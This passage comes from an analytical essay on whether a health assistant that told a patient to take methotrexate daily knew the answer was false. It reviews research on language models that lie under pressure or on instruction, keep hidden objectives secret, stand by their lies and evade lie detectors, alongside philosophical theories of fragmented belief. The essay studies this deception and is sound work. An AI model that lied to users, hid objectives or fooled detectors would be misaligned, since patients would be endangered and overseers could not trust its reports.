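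Many of the failures did not firmly endorse the new answer. In an earlier set of 126 answers from five models with the full history, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false claim and 36 hedged or declined to answer. The hedging suggests that the pressure often weakened a belief without replacing it.

The remaining possibility is blocked retrieval. The false answer now appears in the context several times, which may raise its score or otherwise stop the question from prompting the right answer, as an unlucky wording does. Removing the text would then restore the correct answer, as it did in most cases. In the row with 32 correct answers, the history contained no pressure and no false claim, only the model's own correct answer. If the drop from 41 is real, neither a wish to please nor a changed belief explains it well. But the drop could be chance, or Llama may have taken the instruction to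 disregard earlier claims as covering its own.

These counts don't show which explanation is right, and Dutta and colleagues say that their method does not examine how a model stores knowledge. For the lawyer, then, even a correct answer earlier in the same conversation is not conclusive evidence that the model knew its later answer was false. A human witness who said "weekly" and then "daily" within five minutes would have trouble claiming to have forgotten. But a model can produce the second answer through a process that involves no recognition that it is false, even with the first answer still in its context.

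### False and true documents in the context

A document can be much stronger evidence about medicine than a user's insistence. Suppose the software had fetched a page that said patients take methotrexate daily, either because it was about cancer treatment or because it had a misprint. The assistant's answer would then be like that of a pharmacist who remembers a weekly schedule but defers to what looks like the latest official guidance. The pharmacist may be careless, but is not saying something they know is false.

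MASK leaves out prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer, since these might change the model's belief or make it less certain. Where possible, it also sets its examples in years that the training data covers, so that a model could not reasonably infer that the facts had changed. The prompts in a real dispute have not been screened this way, so the lawyer needs to know everything the software placed in the context before treating answers from a clean conversation as evidence of what the assistant believed.

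It would also be undesirable for a model to keep its beliefs regardless of what it reads. Dutta and colleagues tested a safeguard for cases where a model reversed its answer. It asked the question again in two new conversations and, if the two answers agreed, returned that answer. In one set of 200 cases, this reduced persistent false answers from two to none. But in another 200, where the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to zero. A health assistant with this safeguard could not learn from its context that a manufacturer had changed a dose last week.

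A document in the model's context can also strengthen the lawyer's case. In 27% of the private MASK examples, the instructions state the truth and then encourage the model to tell the user something else. The investigators ask no neutral questions about these facts, because the model already has them in its context. If the health assistant had the correct drug label in its context when it said "once a day", the lawyer would not need to rely on answers from another conversation. The assistant could still have overlooked or misread the line about dosing, but the company could no longer argue that the assistant had no access to the right schedule.

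### The strongest pattern of answers

Without such a document, the best evidence comes from questions asked inside a copy of the disputed context. The lawyer's expert could reproduce the user's conversation up to the last message, with the same instructions and documents, and then replace the user's question with one whose answer depends on the dosing schedule. The expert might ask how many 2.5 mg tablets a patient needs for four weeks at 7.5 mg per dose. The answer is 12 for weekly doses and 84 for daily doses. Sturgeon and colleagues used similar follow-up questions to test whether a model reasons from a claim.

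Suppose the assistant reliably answers "12" in this context but says "once a day" when the user asks for the schedule. The conversation is very unlikely to have given it a general belief that the drug is taken daily, and it clearly has access to the right schedule. An action would be even better evidence. Smith and colleagues point out that if a model only converses, an observer can only compare its words with other words. If the assistant also managed the patient's calendar and set a weekly reminder while telling the patient to take the tablets daily, its action would contradict its statement. The case would be strongest if the assistant also gave the false answer when there was a commission and stopped when there wasn't, which would be further evidence of purpose.

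Even with this pattern, the false answer could be a mistake. Models are also sensitive to wording within a single context, so a question about the number of tablets may prompt the model to recall the weekly schedule when a question about timing does not. It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to the character it plays.

An answer that depends on the commission can also be a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues compare some deceptive behavior in models to an opossum that plays dead when threatened, which misleads predators without the opossum thinking about what they believe. If training had rewarded the assistant for higher sales, it could have learned to say "daily" whenever its instructions mention a commission, without checking that answer against the schedule it uses to count tablets.

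## Asking the model whether it knew

The lawyer could also return to the user's conversation and ask the model. Suppose the lawyer asks "Is that true?" and the model apologizes and gives the right schedule. The lawyer then asks "Did you know it was false when you said it?" and the model replies "Yes, and I should have told you." If a human witness answered this way, it would nearly settle whether the witness had known.

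In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) described an exchange in which ChatGPT cited a study that had supposedly found that tweets increase citations to scientific articles. Davis, who had worked on that question for years, could find no such study and asked for the source. ChatGPT apologised for its mistake. Davis argued that this admission turned what could have been "bullshit", or talk that is indifferent to the truth, into a lie. Several readers objected that the apology was just more generated text, in a pattern the model had learned from people who apologise when challenged.

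A later answer could show that the assistant can recognise a false claim once someone questions it, that it already held the correct information when it made the disputed statement, or that it was aware at the time that the statement was false. The lawyer needs to show that awareness, and asking "Is that true?" doesn't address what the assistant was aware of when it made the statement.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

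Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is actually 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

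Much of this happened because the models answered before working the answer out. Both models gave "yes" or "no" as the first word in more than 95% of their answers. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to establish whether a large number is prime. After writing "no", the models continued with text that fitted it, such as a pair of factors. Checking one proposed factor is far easier because it takes a single division. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the errors about senators disappeared and the error rate on primes fell to 10% or less.

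GPT-4 had probably never stored the fact that 13 does not divide 9677. It worked this out when someone asked, so its later answer shows that it could check the claim but is little evidence of what it knew before. The assistant cannot calculate the methotrexate schedule, though, and has to recall it, so a correct answer to "Is that true?" is some evidence that it had stored the information. A correct answer to a neutral question would be stronger evidence. People seldom ask whether a statement is true unless they doubt it, so the question itself is a hint that the statement is false.

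Every claim that Zhang and colleagues sent back for checking contained an error, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged both right and wrong answers with the same words, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, a small model called Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%. The challenge helped the model find errors, but mainly when it had room for reasoning it had not done when it first answered.

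### Apologies and false confessions

An apology is much weaker evidence than a corrected answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected 32,340 replies. About 33% of the replies contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. Models apologized in 42.4% of replies to strong challenges, such as "That's completely false", and in 22.5% of replies to mild ones. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions had been correct, so nearly all the challenges to those answers were unjustified.

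Models vary widely in how often they back down. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A model can also concede in words without changing its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

Models also confess to habits they were never trained to have. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits, such as dodging requests that could increase animal suffering. The model hadn't been trained to have any of them, but it confessed in 17.5–20% of its answers about each one. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%.

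A model's confession is not necessarily more credible for being detailed, although a human's is when it contains details that only the culprit could know. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and the question largely determined its details. If the lawyer asks whether the assistant hid the weekly schedule to sell more tablets, a confession that mentions tablet sales may only repeat what the question suggested.

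### What the assistant can look back on

You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to judge by outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing your own states that no one else has. An admission by the assistant would be much stronger evidence if the assistant had such access to its state when it wrote "once a day".

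When the assistant answers the lawyer, it has the earlier conversation in its context. Attention can draw on the model's internal states at the words "once a day", so a trace of having recognised the falsehood could in principle affect the reply. But those states depend only on the text up to that point, so they would be the same if the lawyer had typed the wrong answer and labelled it as the assistant's. The random draw that selected "day" leaves no trace except the word itself. If the software has since removed the assistant's original reasoning from the context, the assistant cannot consult it.

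The assistant can say that it knew by relying only on what any reader could infer from the transcript. The transcript contains a false statement about a well-known drug and a questioner who suspects a lie, so "Yes, I knew" is a plausible continuation.

Some apparent cases of self-knowledge have turned out to be guesses that anyone could make from the prompt. Researchers had found that a model could report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out that the model generally reported a low temperature when the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes giving other models the same prompt and sentence and asking them to guess the temperature. If the first model has privileged access to its own setting, its reports should be more accurate than the other models' guesses.

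*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines a kind of report very close to the one the lawyer wants. In an earlier study, models were given a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the stored answer and the false one each figured in their own internal states. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the stored answer and 54% about the false one. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the model's later processing. These were right 50% and 55% of the time, respectively. The model's success therefore doesn't show that it was inspecting its own beliefs.

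The evidence for other kinds of self-knowledge is better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models stated rules they had learned only implicitly, and studies in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

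Even the favourable results mostly concern lasting tendencies. An assistant might accurately predict that it would normally say "once a week" and still be unable to tell why it said "once a day" on one occasion. People have a similar difficulty. The survey describes experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them.

### Evidence that self-reports carry some signal

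Ren and colleagues used self-reports to check their MASK benchmark. After each of GPT-4o's replies to the pressure prompts, they asked a question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its persona. When they excluded evasive replies, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

The match between GPT-4o's admissions and the labels is a real signal, but the single figure doesn't separate missed lies from false admissions. A model that admitted lying every time would also match many labels, since lies were common. The two measures also aren't independent, because both rest on neutral questions. GPT-4o may have checked the same fact again once the pressure was gone.

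A model's denial that it lied is no more reliable than an admission. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, told GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions about its answers. It stood by its lies more than 80% of the time, without being told to. They defined a lie as a false statement made despite "knowing" the truth "in a demonstrable sense", and tested for this knowledge by checking that the model answered an ordinary version of the question correctly at temperature zero. This test rules out ignorance but, like MASK, assumes the model still knows the answer in the context where it lies. Cooney and colleagues' stricter definition requires the model to know in that same context that its statement is false.

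Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that did not depend on the model confessing. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, many unrelated to the lie and some nonsensical, and used a simple classifier to judge from the pattern of answers whether it had lied. The detector also worked on several kinds of lies and models that it had not been trained on.

Cooney and colleagues retested a version of this method on newer models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.85 when the models were instructed to lie, but 0.50 when they had been trained to conceal something. A method that detects instructed lies may therefore be useless for lies that arise in other ways.

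Training can make admissions much more accurate. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest, and then truthfully said whether it had answered correctly. They then gave the model hidden objectives, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told it to keep them secret. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely admitted to one in only 0–1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

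Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that such admissions can reflect what a model believes. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. The benefit for hidden objectives largely disappeared when they trained the model to say, correctly, that those answers were false, but much of it returned when they trained the model to say the answers were true, as it apparently believed.

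These results still give the lawyer little evidence of past awareness. The hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, so the model could find them by reading. The trained model could also expose hidden objectives in transcripts that the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced, only slightly less accurately. When Li and colleagues tested how well the model admitted factual errors, they supplied the earlier answers themselves. The model had not written those answers, so it must have judged 96% of them correctly by checking them. No text in the user's conversation records whether the health assistant knew that "once a day" was wrong.

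### Accusing the assistant after true statements

An expert can measure how reliable this particular assistant's admissions are by making the same accusation about true statements. The expert prepares conversations in which the assistant has just given a correct dosing schedule, asks in each, "Did you know that was false when you said it?", and counts every "yes" as a false confession.

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" 80 times in 100 after false statements and 60 times in 100 after true ones. A "yes" is then only about 1.3 times as likely after a false statement as after a true one. If we initially thought a statement equally likely to be true or false, a "yes" would raise the probability that it was false from 50% to 57%.

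In the methotrexate case, even this small gain is irrelevant, because both sides already agree that the statement was false. They disagree about whether it was a knowing falsehood or an honest error, so the expert also has to compare those two. For honest errors, the expert can use false schedules that the assistant consistently gives in reply to neutral questions, much as Li and colleagues chose their hard questions. For knowing falsehoods, the closest substitute is a false schedule that the assistant gives on instruction, although it answers neutral questions about the drug correctly. The 80 admissions might then be an average of two similar rates:

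| What the assistant had just stated | Admissions per 100 accusations |
|---|---|
| A true schedule | 60 |
| A false schedule that it also gives to neutral questions | 78 |
| A false schedule that it gave only on instruction | 82 |

The assistant's admission is about 1.05 times as likely (82/78) after an instructed falsehood as after an honest error. If the other evidence gave a 20% probability that the assistant knew, its admission would raise this to 21%. An admission from an assistant with rates of 5, 10 and 80 would be much stronger evidence. It would be eight times as likely after an instructed falsehood as after an honest error, and would raise the same 20% to 67%.

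The comparison is fair only if the wording, the force of the accusation and the space for a reply are the same throughout, since experiments by Alnasser and colleagues and by Lee show that these matter. The expert should also delete the instruction to lie before making the accusation, so that the assistant can't find the answer in its context. The expert can then give the same transcripts to a different model and ask whether the assistant knew. If that model answers "yes" just as often in each group, the transcript alone may explain the admissions.

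## Fragmented and in-between belief

Premise 5 of the lawyer's argument is that having the right information available amounts to knowing. One way to test this without relying on what the assistant says about itself is to look at people who contradict themselves honestly. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give a puzzle readers can try: does any English word end in "mt"?

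Most people have to search for a while, and some would give up and say no. The answer is "dreamt". Anyone who reads English well already knew the word and its spelling, and might reply on hearing the answer, "I knew that already." Elga and Rayo suggest that the information was there but was not accessible for answering that particular question.

Someone who says "no" has made a false statement while holding information that refutes it, and would spell "dreamt" correctly a moment later. Yet nobody would conclude that this person knew the answer was false when giving it, even though "I knew that already" sounds like support for premise 5.

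### Lewis on Nassau Street

The theory behind the puzzle owes much to the philosopher David Lewis. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls having once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis explains the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

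On this theory, something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. No fragment contained all three claims, so Lewis did not believe their impossible combination. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker gave a similar rule, which Elga and Rayo quote. Under that rule, a person believes something at a given time if at least one of their belief states at that time entails it.

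*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) compares the older picture of belief to a single map that a person steers by, and the fragmented picture to an atlas. A single map cannot explain why Lucille says she doesn't know when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. High confidence in "Gretl" would predict only the second answer, and low confidence only the first. Allowing contradictions on the single map doesn't help much either. Lewis had conflicting beliefs about the layout of Princeton, but he didn't act as if the layout were impossible. He acted on one consistent picture in some places and on a different one in others.

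Egan also distinguishes ignorance from failing to use information one has. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power, so the friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, which is why people slap their foreheads after such a mistake.

### Knowing the truth without noticing the falsehood

Suppose one of Lewis's fragments had been right about Nassau Street, and he had told a visitor what the other one implied. If one fragment is enough for belief, he believed the truth as he spoke. In *Elusive Knowledge*, Lewis (1996) tentatively extends this rule to knowledge, so that a person knows something if they know it in any one mental compartment. The lawyer could quote this in support of premise 5.

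The lawyer's conclusion does not follow on the same theory, however. To recognise that the statement is false, the speaker has to combine which way the street runs with what he is telling the visitor. If the first is in an inactive fragment and the second is in the active one, no fragment contains both. Lewis points out that a conclusion drawn from premises in disagreeing fragments may be true according to none of them, in which case the person doesn't believe it. The speaker would then know which way the street runs without knowing that he was saying something false. The assistant could be in the same position if neutral questions activate the fragment containing the weekly schedule and the user's conversation does not.

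Elga and Rayo would say that a person believes something only if their access to information predicts enough of what believers ordinarily do. They reject the rule that one fragment is enough. They record a person's access in an *access table*, which lists the conditions under which someone might need information and what is accessible in each. Their example is Jack, who can give the apartment number of his neighbour Beatrice Ogden but cannot name the person in apartment 23-H, much like a model with the reversal curse. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) develops the idea into a theory of decisions. Each condition has its own set of probabilities, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected value under the set for the current condition.

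The assistant's access table might look like this:

| Condition | Schedule accessible |
|---|---|
| Neutral question about how often to take methotrexate | Weekly |
| Question about how many tablets a patient needs for four weeks | Weekly |
| Question about how often to take it, after a long chat about daily medicines | Daily |

Specifying which conversations produce each answer is more informative than saying that the assistant "believes both". Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes both" describes both witnesses equally well, although they would pick different men out of a line-up. The assistant's users likewise need to know which conversations produce "daily".

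Fragments can also be active at the same time. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a chess player, Ron, who plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. One set of beliefs guides Ron's moves and another guides his words. The assistant could be like Ron if it counts tablets for a weekly schedule and tells the user "once a day" in the same conversation. Ron would seem less sincere if his advice were terrible only when he had bet against the classmate he was advising.

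### The danger of too many fragments

If we may add a fragment of belief to fit any pattern of behavior, we never have to count anyone as a liar. The pharmacist from the earlier example writes "daily" on the labels of customers who pay by the tablet and "weekly" on everyone else's. A defence lawyer could claim that the pharmacist has one fragment for each group of customers and was sincere with both.

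Egan calls how to limit fragments an open and urgent question, since a theory that can fit any behavior doesn't explain any. Elga and Rayo want the conditions in an access table to be fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behavior as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. This rules out the weakest excuses, such as "The assistant believed 'daily' in this one conversation", which predicts nothing about any other conversation. "After a long chat about daily medicines, it treats weekly medicines as daily" predicts errors about other drugs and other patients, which an expert can look for. But "when the customer pays by the tablet" is also a systematic condition, so this requirement alone is not enough to distinguish a fragment from a lie.

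Norby raises a more basic objection in *Against fragmentation*. Norby argues that calling a fragment active only means that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it, so the claim that people act on a belief when its fragment is active is empty. That leaves only the claim that a believer acts as if something were true in some circumstances, which people who don't believe it also do. In an example based on one of Stalnaker's, you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Stalnaker calls this attitude acceptance. Liars, one might add, also act as if a falsehood were true in a limited setting.

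Norby prefers to explain the cases by how memory depends on cues. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may manage it when given the letters "Sal". The account of keys and values in a language model is the same kind of explanation and doesn't mention fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, instead treat fragmentation as a theory of how minds actually store beliefs, which would let psychologists test for fragments independently. The abstract of *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the risk on each side: fragments may explain very little, or the evidence may refute them.

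A dispute about the assistant can be examined without first deciding whether fragments are real. The useful evidence is the list of conditions under which the assistant does and does not give the right schedule. Calling one of those conditions a fragment doesn't show that the assistant was sincere under that condition.

### People who only partly believe

For some speakers, it may not be quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they fail to believe it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this an *in-between state of belief* in *In-between Believing* (2001).

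*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) presents the theory behind this definition. On this account, to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the cluster of dispositions that we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, go there for a beer, be surprised to find none, and be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions concern behavior, conscious experience and reasoning, and none of them is necessary or sufficient by itself. How close the match must be depends on the context, and Schwitzgebel leaves that to the judgment of whoever is describing the person.

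On this account, the question "Did he know when he said it?" sometimes has no yes-or-no answer, because once we have described everything the speaker was disposed to do, think and feel, there is no further fact about what he believed. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, applies the idea to people who are not lying when they say that all races are equally intelligent, but whose habits suggest that they assume otherwise.

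Schwitzgebel treats actual liars separately. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, might tell a thirsty guest that he has none. This doesn't count against his believing that there is beer in the fridge, because his decision to lie excuses him from behaving as a believer usually would. Schwitzgebel says that if Joe denied having beer without any intention to lie, outside pressure or misunderstanding, we would naturally conclude that he didn't realize it was there.

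The lawyer's reasoning risks becoming circular. Whether "once a day" counts against the assistant's belief in the weekly schedule depends on whether the assistant was lying, which in turn depends on whether it believed the weekly schedule. Schwitzgebel's suggestion that excused departures tend to stay within narrow circumstances offers a partial way out. When no thirsty guest threatens his supply, Joe again behaves like someone who believes there is beer in his fridge. For the assistant, the narrow circumstances would be conversations in which the company's instructions mention a commission. However, an honest error can also be limited to narrow circumstances if a particular wording happens to cause it.

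Critics suspect that in-between cases have an ordinary explanation. If a belief is a representation stored in the mind, it would seem to be either there or not. Schwitzgebel considers this a weakness of theories that treat beliefs this way, but *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues that they can explain in-between cases. Rowbottom's *"In-between believing" and degrees of belief* (2007) argues that Schwitzgebel has not ruled out the simpler explanation that the person has a middling degree of belief.

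Rowbottom's suggestion does not fit the witness with the two faces. A witness with moderate confidence that the culprit had a beard would hesitate, but this one is confident both times. The appeal to stored representations is harder to dismiss, especially for a model, because an expert could in principle inspect its weights. But finding the weekly schedule there would show only that the assistant had stored it, not that it was using it.

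### Knowing while thinking you are guessing

Both theories so far tie knowledge closely to belief. Colin Radford, in *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966), argues that a person can know something without believing it. Jean, a French-speaking Canadian, insists that he knows no English history. When a friend presses him to answer questions anyway, he gets several right, including the year Elizabeth I died (1603). Jean had learned the dates at school but has forgotten doing so, and he thinks he is guessing. Radford concludes that Jean knew the answers. Lewis, in *Elusive Knowledge*, likewise allows that a timid student can know an answer but lack the confidence to believe it.

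Of all these theories, Radford's makes premise 5 easiest for the lawyer to establish. Under this theory, the assistant doesn't need to be confident of something, or even believe it, to know it, so long as its right answers come from what it learned in training.

But suppose the friend had worded the question differently and Jean had answered "1613". By Radford's standard, Jean might still have known the right year, since he had learned it and could produce it when asked another way. Yet he would have regarded "1613" as a guess, as he did "1603", and it would be absurd to accuse him of saying something he knew was false. If knowing requires so little, a person can know the truth and still make an honest mistake about it, so the lawyer would win the argument over the word "knew" without showing the dishonesty that made the argument matter.

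Many philosophers deny that Jean knows anything about the matter. He has no reason to trust 1603 over any other year that might occur to him, and he couldn't responsibly rely on it. Perhaps his schooling merely improved his guesses. Radford's defenders can reply that Jean gave the right year because he had learned it, not just by luck.

The same disagreement would arise if the assistant always answered "probably once a week, but I'm not certain". Radford's view implies that the assistant could still know the schedule despite hedging. His critics could say that training had only improved its guesses.

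### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose the assistant answers "once a week" to nearly every neutral question but reliably answers "once a day" after conversations like the user's. The theories then lead to different conclusions.

| Theory | Did the assistant know the schedule? | Did it know that "once a day" was false? |
|---|---|---|
| One fragment is enough | Yes | Only if the same fragment also covered what it was telling the user |
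| Access must predict enough of what believers do | Depends on how many conditions bring out "weekly" | Not if only "daily" was accessible in that conversation |
| In-between belief | Perhaps only partly | Perhaps no definite answer, unless it was lying |
| Knowledge without confidence | Yes | Not settled by its knowing the schedule |

The theories differ mainly in the middle column, which concerns premise 5. In the last column, none of them unconditionally supports the lawyer's conclusion. That conclusion requires more than premise 5, because a speaker can know a fact without noticing that a statement contradicts it.

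The lawyer's position would be stronger on all four theories if the company had kept the assistant's reasoning and it read, "The schedule for arthritis is weekly. I will tell the user to take it daily." The correct schedule and the plan to say something else would then appear together, and it would be hard to argue that they belonged to separate fragments. The transcripts the lawyer has contain nothing like this.

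### Belief in language models

Schwitzgebel has also proposed a test for language models. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, write that he introduced a separate concept, "belief*", which covers behavior and reasoning but not conscious experience. The behavioral part requires that the model "consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content" when asked directly about P.

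The assistant passes this test on the lawyer's questions, but when the user also asked directly, it answered "once a day". As with a stable disposition, the result depends on which conversations count. The test also gives great weight to one disposition, answering when asked, although in Schwitzgebel's earlier account of people, no single disposition was sufficient for belief.

Ward and colleagues also tested reasoning by checking whether models accept the consequences of what they say. A model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also agree that blackbirds have wings. Some models did this more coherently than others. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that models can exhibit consistent beliefs. The lawyer's argument requires that consistency to extend beyond answering questions, but Ward and colleagues warn that it may not, and that question answering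 gives only a narrow view of belief.

It is hard to know how much consistency to demand of a model. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) found that models with about 100 million weights answered paraphrased questions consistently less than 70% of the time, and concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence about a modern assistant. The paper also warned that strict definitions of belief would exclude many beliefs that people really hold, and this point still applies. Lewis had beliefs about Nassau Street even though he contradicted himself, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a higher standard.

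Access tables suit models well because they make no assumptions about how a mind works. Elga and Rayo say that the tables could compare customers of very different alien species in a cantina. The tables also don't distinguish between information that someone has stored and information that they can produce quickly on demand. In an analogy Elga and Rayo borrow, some book buyers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it to order.

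In one respect, an expert could draw up a more reliable access table for a model than for a person. Nobody can restore the beliefs Lewis had before he noticed the contradiction. But if the company has kept the same weights, software and settings, an expert can rerun the user's conversation a thousand times without the model learning anything in between.

### Bringing the fragments together

That advantage comes from a large difference between models and people. When Lewis eventually put his beliefs together, he at once came to think that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest. A person's fragments of belief persist from one day to the next, and reflection can bring them together. This is partly why we expect people to sort out their contradictions. For example, a pharmacist who has already noticed one mislabeled bottle of methotrexate has much less excuse for the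 second.

The assistant can compare the two answers only within a single context. If the lawyer shows it both, it will probably choose "once a week". But without a memory feature, the next patient's conversation begins with no record of that comparison, so the assistant may repeat the error indefinitely without ever having a chance to learn from it.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) gave an older model a lasting memory. When asked whether a swallow has gills, the model answered yes, but it answered no when the system reminded it of its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The system also stored the model's answers and reversed those that conflicted most with the rest. In tests on facts about animals and plants, this made the system's answers more accurate and more consistent. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the improvement came from the surrounding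 software. A health assistant with a memory like this would be more like Lewis, and its contradictions would be harder to excuse than those of a model that starts afresh each time.

Fragmentation can have advantages, though. Egan argued in a 2008 paper that people who form some of their beliefs unreliably may be better off if those beliefs stay separate from the rest, so that errors don't spread. Patients benefit in the same way if one user's mistaken claim about methotrexate doesn't affect the assistant's answers to everyone else.

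Egan also asks how fragmented a subject can be and still be a single subject, and imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. Such cases are science fiction for people, but language models routinely hold separate conversations with no shared memory. If no single believer took part in both the user's conversation and the lawyer's, the transcripts record two speakers who disagree, and the one who said "once a day" may not have known what the other would say.

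## Whether one belief explains the varied answers, and whose it is

A weather forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain may tell one caller to carry an umbrella and another to go ahead with a picnic. One steady belief explains both answers, even though they sound inconsistent. If the health assistant works similarly, its varied answers about methotrexate could also come from one belief. The lawyer would then have to explain whose belief it was, since the user and the lawyer talked to the assistant in separate conversations.

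### Inferring a belief from answers

*Interpretationism* goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider whether language models are like printing presses, which only transmit what people wrote. One difficulty they raise is that models can use new names for new things, which would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions.

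In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) base an experiment on interpretationism. They infer a hidden degree of belief from some of a model's answers and check whether it predicts the others.

The study used yes-or-no questions whose answers a model could only estimate, in three domains. The model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from a short medical profile, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient had the disease. Some of these prompts stated how likely the event had to be before the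 model should say yes, or how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model believes that the answer is yes. For a decision, their formula is

ln[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)]

Each side contains the logarithm of some odds (a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1). α and β are specific to the prompt and stay the same for every patient or player. Together they set a threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. β also controls how sharply the answers change around that threshold. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

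### Two answers that only look incompatible

Suppose a patient's methotrexate has run out early, and the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient has been taking it daily by mistake. A nurse asks the assistant whether to phone the patient, and wants to call if the chance of a mistake is at least 10%. A clerk asks whether to record the mistake in the patient's file, and wants to do so only if it is more likely than not. The assistant tells the nurse yes and the clerk no. Someone who saw only the answers might think the assistant had changed its mind about the overdose.

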